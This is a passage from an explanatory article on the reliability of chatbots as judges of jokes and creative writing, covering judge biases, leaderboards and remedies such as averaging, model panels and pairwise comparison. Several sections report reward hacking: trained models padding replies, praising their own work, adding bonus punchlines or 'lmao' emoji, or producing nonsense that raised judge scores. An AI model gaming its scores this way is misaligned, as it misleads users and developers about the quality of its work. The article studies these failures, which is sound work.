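Another commenter rewarded jokes for being unfunny instead. The model phi-4-reasoning wrote a question about a coffee bean failing at prom, followed by a long string of nonsense syllables and an explanation of why this was one of the least funny jokes in the world. The explanation described a different joke. O4-mini gave the output 10 out of 10 for unfunniness, which is hard to dispute, but the text was no longer a joke.

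*OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible* describes a second informal experiment, which loosely reproduced agg's. The reward was a humour score multiplied by a score for relevance to a given topic, so a joke that ignored the topic would get little reward however funny the judge found it. The resulting jokes looked quite different from agg's, so this kind of training doesn't always produce talking cats and deals with the devil.

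### Shortcuts to a higher score

Researchers call it reward hacking when training raises a score without improving what the score is meant to measure. The usual explanation, described in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), is that the scoring model relies partly on features that merely tend to accompany quality, so the more training raises the score, the further the score can drift from quality.

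In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained models on mathematics problems and found that the first flaw to spread was usually one that the model already produced fairly often and the judge often accepted. If jokes work the same way, the extra punchline would be a good candidate to spread first.

Models trained on scores for creative writing often learn to raise those scores without writing better, by making their responses longer or praising their own work. *Writing-Zero* (2025) compared versions of a model trained with different scoring methods. With a conventional reward model, which is trained to give each text a numerical score, responses averaged 1,872 units long, and the model added an average of 417 units of unnecessary explanation or praise for its own work. With the paper's own scoring method, those averages fell to 1,292 and 58.

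*jokegen2-1t-rl*, another informal joke-writing project, includes a rule against explaining the joke or signalling laughter. According to the project's description, the model would otherwise learn to add something like "lmao" and a skull emoji to everything.

Even a judge trained on people's ratings can have blind spots. For a master's thesis, *Generating humor with information-theoretic reward signals*, Lange (2026) trained a model to write captions for *New Yorker* cartoons. Lange first trained the model on good human captions, then used reinforcement learning with rewards from a humour judge trained on human ratings, a formula that balanced surprise against relevance, or both.

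None of the versions trained with reinforcement learning wrote funnier captions than the model had before that training, and some began producing degenerate text. In a study with 920 rankings, people strongly preferred human captions and did not rank the captions from reinforcement learning above the earlier model's.

Lange found that the humour judge responded to surface features such as tone. For one cartoon, people preferred "Pachydermatologists", a caption that makes sense only if the reader sees the hunters in the picture as parasites on an animal's skin, but the judge ranked a more generic skin-care joke higher, "I prefer it to the spray". Deleting the @ symbol from captions also raised the judge's score in 70.5% of cases.

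Shortcuts can also spread beyond the setting where they were rewarded. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates why the company's models kept mentioning goblins. Use of the word in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced much of the problem to a reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality that was meant to be playful. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same request.

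The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion even when the model wasn't told to be nerdy. Some of the model's own outputs then became training data, which reinforced the habit. OpenAI doesn't say whether a model judge produced the reward, but the process resembles the example of the extra punchline, in which each round of selection makes a favoured habit more common.

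Training on a model judge's verdicts sometimes works. *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (2025) reports that a small model trained this way achieved "excellence rates" of 92.4% to 96.6% on three measures, ahead of GPT-4o. The model also generally did better than a version trained with a conventional reward model. The judge only passed or failed each text, so a text that had passed couldn't score higher by becoming more extreme. But models can still learn to fool a pass-or-fail judge, as Lyu and colleagues' models did.

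### Letting GPT-4o choose the prompt

A misleading score can cause similar problems without any training. *Is Prompt Engineering the Creativity Knob for Large Language Models?* (Morain and Ventura, 2025) used GPT-4o's scores to search for a better joke-writing prompt. At each step, the model received up to 20 of the best prompts so far, with their scores, and wrote a new one. GPT-4o then wrote five jokes from that prompt and scored each for funniness, originality and creativity. The prompt's score was the average across the jokes, counting any joke that was too long or already online as zero.

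Morain and Ventura ran the search for 100 steps and repeated it for poems, six-word stories and very short fiction. For comparison, they used a plain request for a short joke that was "completely new and original". The winning joke prompt began, "Craft a joke so unique and hilarious it transforms the comedy landscape!"

Morain and Ventura also tested a handwritten prompt, and gave the plain prompt to DeepSeek's R1, a model that reasons before it answers. For each method, they used GPT-4o's scores to pick the best of ten pieces, and repeated this until they had ten winners in each genre. In a survey with 189 responses, people rated pieces from 1 to 5 and ranked one piece from each method, with 4 points for first place and 1 for last.

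| Method | People's average rating | GPT-4o's overestimate | People's average ranking points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 3.28 | 0.19 | 2.74 |
| Prompt written by hand | 3.33 | 0.53 | 2.52 |
| Optimised prompt | 3.27 | 0.76 | 2.15 |
| Plain prompt, R1 | 3.24 | 0.84 | 2.58 |

Adding GPT-4o's overestimates to people's ratings gives its average scores, about 3.5 for the plain prompt's writing and 4.0 for the optimised prompt's. By these scores, the search improved the writing by half a point. But people rated the two prompts' writing almost equally, and in direct comparisons they ranked the optimised prompt's work significantly below that of every other method.

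These figures combine all four genres, so the results for jokes alone could differ. Some overestimation is normal, because the highest-scoring piece in a batch tends to be one the judge overrated. But every method went through the same selection, and GPT-4o overrated the optimised prompt's work four times as much as the plain prompt's.

The overestimate for the plain prompt was small partly because GPT-4o's errors offset each other. It underrated the originality of the jokes, poems and short fiction by about a point and overrated the work elsewhere.

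The search may also have made the jokes more alike. On a measure of difference in meaning, pairs of jokes from the optimised prompt were 0.52 apart on average, compared with 0.75 for the plain prompt. Morain and Ventura think longer prompts may restrict what a model writes, so the scoring isn't necessarily the cause.

The joke that GPT-4o scored highest, written by R1, is about a router that goes to couples therapy. The punchline piles up puns about signals and cables, and a final line in brackets begins with "Bonus". Qwen had also started adding bonus punchlines when it trained on GPT-4.1's scores. Veale uses the router joke as an example of models stretching a weak joke with easy puns, like an amateur comedian who lacks confidence. The two experiments show how a judge can reward extra material in a joke that should have been shorter, but both used OpenAI judges and they don't establish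 that judges generally favor bonus punchlines.

### Revising a draft until the score rises

A user can create a similar loop in a chat by asking the model to keep scoring and improving its joke until the score reaches 8. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) points out that this can lead to reward hacking even though the model's weights stay fixed, because the feedback in the context changes what the model writes next.

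The score may rise even if the joke doesn't improve. In the invented scarecrow example, each new request for a score has a 30% chance of producing an 8. If the chatbot writes five equally funny versions and scores each in a new conversation, there is an 83% chance that at least one gets an 8 (1 − 0.7^5). A user who stops at the first 8 would probably think the revisions had worked.

Systematic error could make the revisions harmful. The German researcher Christoph Heilig gave OpenAI's GPT models increasingly far-fetched versions of a simple text. According to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026), the models consistently rated pseudo-literary nonsense higher, even with their reasoning features on. A loop that always kept the higher-scoring version could therefore turn a plain sentence into nonsense while its scores kept rising.

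R1 offers a partial test of self-revision, because it assesses possible jokes, poems and stories several times in its written reasoning before it answers. People still didn't prefer its work to GPT-4o's from the same plain prompt. Morain and Ventura take this as a sign that R1 is also a limited judge of creative work. But R1 and GPT-4o are different models, so we can't tell from this comparison whether R1 would have done worse without assessing its drafts.

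A panel of models may not solve the problem. In an online discussion in 2026, one participant presented six short stories as close to the best that AI could write. Each had gone through hundreds of edits, ratings and comparisons by leading models, and models outside the panel also rated them highly. Another participant thought the stories had the worst habits of machine writing. That is only one reader's opinion, but high ratings from outside models are weak evidence of quality if those models tend to score writing the same way the panel does.

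### Leaderboards with a model judge

Leaderboards that rank chatbots by their creative writing can average hundreds of scores for each chatbot. Averaging reduces random error but not the judge's bias, so it can make a wrong ranking look more certain.

Suppose one chatbot's jokes are funnier than another's by an average of 0.3 standard deviations, and the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.22 with people's ratings. The two chatbots' scores will differ by about 0.07 standard deviations on average (0.3 × 0.22). Now suppose the judge also scores the weaker chatbot's jokes 0.1 standard deviations higher because of their style. The table shows how often the funnier chatbot would come first.

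| Jokes scored per chatbot | Random error only | With a bias towards the weaker chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 68% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 93% | 22% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 1% |

Rating more jokes averages out random error but not the judge's bias, so the ranking becomes more consistently wrong. A judge without that bias would reverse the order.

The three judges in *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* agreed on how to rank the joke-writing models. But they all overrated machine-written jokes, so a leaderboard that mixed human and machine entries would have been misleading.

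It is less clear how much the rankings on a large creative-writing leaderboard would change with a different judge. The closest recent evidence comes from rankings of medical answers, where Ansari and colleagues found that self-preference reached almost three places out of eight for one model. Replacing a judge that is also a contestant could therefore change the order noticeably, although medical answers may not be a good guide to jokes.

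Changing the judge can also reveal tricks that a model learned in training. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) trained a model to continue conversations, using a small Qwen model as the judge. The trained model learned to write overlong, excessively polite replies and to repeat earlier turns word for word. A reward based on length led to new tricks. All of these tricks were less effective on Claude Opus 4.5, which was not used in the training. On a leaderboard scored by the small Qwen judge, they would have kept their full effect.

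The risk is greater when developers train a model on criteria like the leaderboard's. According to its description, *jokegen2-1t-rl* has scoring criteria that resemble the approach that helped the Chinese model Kimi do well on EQ-Bench, a benchmark whose creative-writing leaderboard uses a model judge. Such training may improve the writing, but if it also teaches a model to produce what that kind of judge scores highly, the model's rank will overstate how much readers would enjoy its work.

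Some contests leave the final decision to people. *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Tikhonov and Ivanov, 2026) describes an entry in a humour-writing contest in which people chose between pairs of jokes. The team selected its jokes with a model trained on human comparisons, including about 2,500 the team had collected, instead of asking a model for a funniness score. If the model chose badly, voters could still prefer another team's joke.

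## How can a more dependable score be obtained?

A chatbot's score for the scarecrow joke can be wrong because of random variation, the wording of the question, a number from earlier in the conversation, or a difference between the chatbot's taste in jokes and the audience's. The easiest remedies reduce only the random error. Correcting the chatbot's taste requires information about what people find funny.

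### Averaging repeated scores

A user can ask for a score in several new conversations and average them. If each score is an independent draw, averaging divides the random error by the square root of the number of scores. The invented scores for the scarecrow joke have a standard deviation of 0.7, which would fall to 0.31 for an average of five scores and 0.22 for an average of ten.

The Spearman–Brown formula, which two psychologists published separately in 1910, predicts how much averaging improves reliability. If one rating has a reliability of r, the average of n ratings has a reliability of

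n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

When r is 0.4, the average of five ratings has a reliability of (5 × 0.4) / (1 + 4 × 0.4) = 0.77, and the average of ten has a reliability of 4 / 4.6 = 0.87. Each additional rating adds less than the one before, and reaching 0.95 would take 29 ratings.

The formula counts everything the ratings have in common as real quality, including biases such as a chatbot's preference for puns, which averaging doesn't remove. Suppose a single score has a reliability of 0.4 and a correlation of 0.22 with an audience's ratings, about the correlation found for GPT-4.1 in the Oogiri study. Averaging ten scores would raise the correlation to about 0.32, but no number of repeats could raise it above 0.35 (0.22 / √0.4). It would still fall short of 1 because of the chatbot's consistent tastes and the noise in the audience's own ratings.

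A majority vote over three runs made judges slightly more accurate in Haldar and Hockenmaier's tests. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, report a larger gain from averaging. Their judges scored four answers to each of 1,753 questions on a scale of 1 to 10, and were correct if the best answer got the highest score. The questions covered facts, mathematics and safety, among other subjects, but not humour. GPT-5.4 was correct 71.7% of the time with one score per answer and 81.5% with an average of eight. Averaging three scores gave most of the improvement. Averaging helped even at temperature 0, because repeated scores still differed.

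Much of that gain came from breaking ties, which counted as errors. Averaging cut ties from 20.4% of questions to 4.5%. By subtraction, GPT-5.4 gave a worse answer the top score on 7.9% of questions with single scores and on 14% with averages. If coin tosses had settled the ties, half of them correctly, accuracy would have been about 82% with single scores and 84% with averages. Averaging is still better than a coin toss for separating two jokes that both scored 7, but perhaps not by much.

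Jokes whose scores vary more need more repeat ratings. In *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026) divide a fixed number of requests among texts in proportion to the variance of each text's scores (the square of the standard deviation). Suppose a user can make 20 requests to rate two jokes, whose scores have standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.9. The variances are 0.09 and 0.81, so the first joke gets 2 requests and the second gets 18. Both average scores then have a standard deviation of 0.21. With 10 requests each, the standard deviations of the averages would be 0.09 and 0.28, so the second joke's average would be less reliable than under the 2 and 18 split.

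Because nobody knows the variances in advance, the method starts with the same number of requests for every text, then uses each further request on the text whose average seems least certain. Saha and colleagues simulated this with stored ratings of 1,000 chatbot answers from two small models. About 50,000 requests allocated this way kept the largest error roughly as low as 100,000 requests spread evenly did.

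Saha and colleagues' method won't help someone who wants only five scores for each of ten jokes, because its first stage, which gives every answer the same number of requests, took about 20 requests per answer. The method also aims to avoid a large error on any text. A user who only wants the best joke would do better to use the extra requests on the leading few, since a more precise score for a clearly weak joke wouldn't change the choice. Saha and colleagues measured error against the judge's own long-run average, so the method wouldn't correct a chatbot's consistent bias, such as a preference for puns.

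### Asking several models

A panel of different models can reduce the influence of one model's quirks, including a preference for its own work. It helps less with mistakes the models share. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges labelled 1,000 items with known answers. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent.

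The paper estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth from the average correlation between the judges' errors, c. For k judges, the number is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × c)

The nine judges had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes them equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. A hundred judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.5.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten judges, which together provided only as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones, even when their vote was unanimous. Judges still shared errors when they differed in model family, prompt style or training seed. Neither paper covers humour, but the five models in the Cards Against Humanity study agreed with one another more than with people, so agreement within a panel choosing jokes may well also be weaker evidence than the number of judges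 suggests. Disagreement within a panel is still a useful warning.

### Comparing jokes in pairs

Asking a chatbot to choose the better of two jokes prevents it from giving both a 7. It also removes the effect of some models scoring more harshly than others. But a chatbot that judges humor poorly can still choose the worse joke.

Tikhonov and Ivanov, whose contest entry came first in English and Chinese and second in Spanish, compared three ways of predicting which of two jokes people would choose. The first asked a model which joke was better. The other two had a model rate the jokes on 17 features, such as wordplay and a clear punchline, and then used people's past choices to learn how much each feature mattered. In one version the model rated each joke alone, and in the other it rated the two jokes against each other.

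| Source of people's choices | Model asked directly | Trained, jokes rated alone | Trained, jokes rated in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit votes | 41% | 63% | 83% |
| Paid raters | 32% | 58% | 64% |
| Visitors to the team's own site | 37% | 45% | 77% |

Comparing pairs worked better than rating items one at a time once the system had learned from people. Asking directly did worse than chance (50%). Tikhonov and Ivanov don't explain this, but ties or unusable replies may have counted as errors. What a system learned also didn't always carry over to a new audience. One trained on Reddit votes predicted the site visitors' choices only 51% of the time.

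Pairwise judging introduces a new problem, because the order of the jokes can affect the choice. Suppose a judge picks the first of two equally funny jokes 70% of the time. If the user always puts the scarecrow joke first, it will usually win. If the user asks in both orders, each joke wins both times in 21% of cases (0.7 × 0.3), and the verdicts conflict in the other 58%. Counting conflicting verdicts as ties gives neither joke an advantage. Asking in both orders doesn't correct a preference for puns or long jokes, because that preference favors the same joke in either order.

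Position can matter even more in a longer list. In a preliminary test for *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (2026), two models ranked randomly ordered lists of texts by how funny they were. Llama 70B put the first text in last place 39% of the time, and Qwen 72B did so 67% of the time. The lists seem to have contained five texts, so chance would give 20%.

Scoring one joke at a time doesn't entirely avoid position bias. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) treats a scoring rubric as a multiple-choice question and reports that six judges favoured certain positions in the list of possible scores. The remedy is to repeat the request with the list rearranged so that each score appears equally often in each position.

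Pairwise choices can also be circular. A chatbot might prefer the scarecrow joke to a joke about a router, the router joke to one about a cat, and the cat joke to the scarecrow joke. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, looked for such cycles in four models' choices between summaries of news articles. The study used 30 articles with eight summaries each, and the models compared every pair three times.

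Only 0.8% to 4.1% of groups of three summaries formed a cycle, depending on the judge and the quality it was judging, but between 33% and 67% of the articles had at least one. Each article had eight summaries, which make 56 groups of three, so a rate of 2% would produce about one cycle per article on average. Ten jokes make 120 groups of three, so a user who compared every pair should not be surprised to find one or two cycles.

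Gupta and Kumar tried removing the cycles by reversing as few choices as possible. Overall, the resulting rankings matched people's rankings no better than those based on how many comparisons each summary had won. For one judge, Mistral Small, the correlation with people's rankings was 0.07 with both methods. A cycle is more useful as a sign that three jokes are too close to rank.

Counting wins works when every joke has faced every other. For incomplete tournaments, *HumorRank* uses the Bradley–Terry model, which finds the ratings that best explain who beat whom. On its scale, a competitor 100 points ahead should win 64% of the time. The competitors were nine chatbots rather than individual jokes. The two model judges had to identify what made the winning joke work and where the loser failed. Their rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.889, meaning they agreed on the order of 34 of the 36 pairs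 of chatbots. This is good evidence of stability across judges, although two judges can share a bias. In a separate check on pairs of funny jokes, people agreed with the model judge about as well as they agreed with one another.

### Giving a range instead of a number

A reader can't tell from a score of 7 whether people would probably give the joke between 6 and 8 or anything from 2 to 10. Gupta and Kumar calculated such ranges, which they call prediction sets, by comparing an AI judge's past scores with people's.

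To apply the method to jokes, a researcher could take 99 jokes, each with a chatbot's score and a panel's average score rounded to a whole number, and sort the 99 gaps between the two scores from smallest to largest. If the 90th gap is 2 points, a new joke that the chatbot scores 7 gets a range of 5 to 9.

This works because the new joke's gap is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100, if the joke comes from the same kind of collection. The panel's score will therefore fall inside the range at least 90% of the time. That guarantee is an average over all jokes, so the range could almost always contain the panel's score for puns but do so much less often for satire.

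For the news summaries, which the judges scored from 1 to 5, many of the ranges were too wide to be useful. The average range for relevance contained about three of the five possible scores. For fluency, it contained between 4.8 and 5 of them, so a judge's score was almost no help in predicting what people thought of a particular summary. This was partly because nearly all the summaries were fluent. Ranges for jokes are unlikely to be narrow, because model scores matched people's ratings so weakly in the Oogiri study.

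Gupta and Kumar also propose treating a wide range as a sign that a text is hard to judge. Their evidence for this is weak, because the permitted gap is the same for every text that a judge scores on a given quality. If the gap is 2 points on a scale from 1 to 5, a summary that scores 3 gets a range of 1 to 5, while one that scores 5 gets a range of 3 to 5. The second range is narrower because the scale ends at 5, and it would be narrower even if the second summary were harder to judge.

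### Showing the judge a scored example

Lail and Markham also tested whether showing the judge a scored example helps. The example was an answer to a different question, with a score from GPT-5.4. With one score per answer, accuracy rose from 71.7% to between 72.4% and 73.8%, which is within the margin of error. With eight scores per answer, the example made almost no difference (81.7% compared with 81.5%). An example from an unrelated subject did about as well as one from the same subject.

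The judge model scored the example itself, so the score couldn't give it any information about people's standards. A score from people might help more. In the earlier experiment by Li, Dou and colleagues, adding an answer with full marks generally brought judges' scores closer to human ratings.

One sentence about what to look for helped more than the example did. For mathematics, the sentence was about whether the reasoning was valid and the final answer accurate. Across all subjects, such sentences raised accuracy to 74.7% with one score and 83.6% with eight. It's harder to write such a sentence for jokes. Following the rule about saving a single realisation for the last sentence produced the joke about sourdough and family history.

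A chosen reference and an accidental anchor both put a number in the context, but a good reference also includes the joke that received the number, uses a score from the intended audience, and stays the same for every joke the chatbot judges. A remark such as "Another chatbot gave this a 3" does none of these things. Even a good reference can act as an anchor, so it is safer to include several jokes from different parts of the scale.

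A researcher can test for anchoring by replacing a weak example joke that people rated 3 with a strong one that they rated 8. Both examples fit the same standard, so the scores of other jokes should stay about the same. If those scores move towards 8, the example's number is raising them.

### Scoring a joke for a particular audience

One way to specify an audience is to have a model judge a joke from that audience's point of view. Veale's joke generator does this by rating how offensive a joke is to a topic's fans and to its critics. It normally keeps jokes whose two ratings differ by at least 20 points out of 100, on the theory that a joke that divides an audience makes a point.

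The method asks chatbots to predict offence instead of laughter, which they predict badly. Veale expects them to do better with offence because companies train them extensively to avoid causing it. In Veale's similar work on irony, ratings of positivity and believability were more useful than a direct rating of irony.

A gap in offensiveness does not measure funniness, however. Fans and critics of scarecrows would presumably find the scarecrow joke equally harmless, so its gap would be near zero no matter how much people laughed. The threshold also drops by a tenth after each batch, because some topics produce few divisive jokes. With a starting threshold of 35, getting ten acceptable jokes about string theory took 111 attempts. Veale has published 5,000 pairs of jokes that share a set-up but fall on different sides of the threshold. These could help researchers check whether the gap is linked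 to human laughter, which is still untested.

Before ChatGPT's success as a judge, *Crowd Score* (Góes, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) simulated an audience by having GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, vote on 52 jokes as four people with different tastes. Two enjoyed friendly or self-affirming humour, and two enjoyed aggressive or self-mocking humour. Each joke's score was its number of "funny" votes, from 0 to 4.

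The scores broadly followed people's ratings. The aggressive and self-mocking voters found more jokes funny, as expected, since all the jokes were aggressive or self-mocking. But GPT-3 may simply have matched the word "aggressive" to an aggressive joke. Góes and colleagues didn't compare the voters with real people who had those tastes.

Their results also show that remedies can interfere with each other. Adding an example of a funny joke and an unfunny one made GPT-3's ordinary votes more accurate, but it made all four voters behave alike. Wording also affected how well GPT-3 separated good jokes from bad ones. Without examples, its balanced accuracy was 70% when the alternative to "funny" was "boring" and 60% when it was "not funny".

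### A procedure for a chat user

These steps are for someone who wants to choose from a batch of jokes. Most of the evidence for them comes from tasks other than humour.

1. Open a new conversation, with memory off if the app allows it. This keeps earlier scores and opinions out of the context.
2. Paste in several jokes without naming the author or hinting at a favourite. Include a non-joke, such as the riddle whose answer is "a polyglot". If the chatbot rates it as highly as the real jokes, ignore the ratings.
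3. Describe the audience, and ask which of two jokes that audience would find funnier. For a long list, ask for the best few and then compare those in pairs.
4. Ask again in another new conversation with the order reversed. Treat any pair with conflicting verdicts as a tie.
5. Settle the ties by reading the jokes, or by telling them to someone.

### A procedure for a researcher

A researcher needs to show how far the scores deserve trust, which takes more work.

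1. **Repeat the request.** Score a varied batch of jokes at least five times under identical conditions and calculate alpha. Use the Spearman–Brown formula to decide how many scores to average.
2. **Vary the wording.** Change the phrasing, the order of the jokes and the order of the possible scores. Besides their minimum reliability of 0.7, Choi and colleagues require a measure of variation between wordings below 0.1. When GPT-4o rated the coherence of summaries, its reliability was an excellent 0.94, but its variation between wordings was 0.29, so it failed.
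3. **Add other judges.** Choose models from different companies, and leave out any that wrote the jokes. Estimate how many independent judges the panel is worth.
4. **Collect human ratings.** Have several members of the intended audience rate a sample of the jokes, and measure how well they agree. Calculate the correlation with the model's scores for real jokes only, because non-jokes can inflate it. Keep some ratings aside until the prompt is final, so that the last test uses jokes that played no part in choosing it.
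5. **Report the uncertainty.** Publish a range for each score, the share of pairs whose verdict changed with the order, and the agreement among the human raters. If the ranges of the two leading jokes overlap heavily, report a tie.
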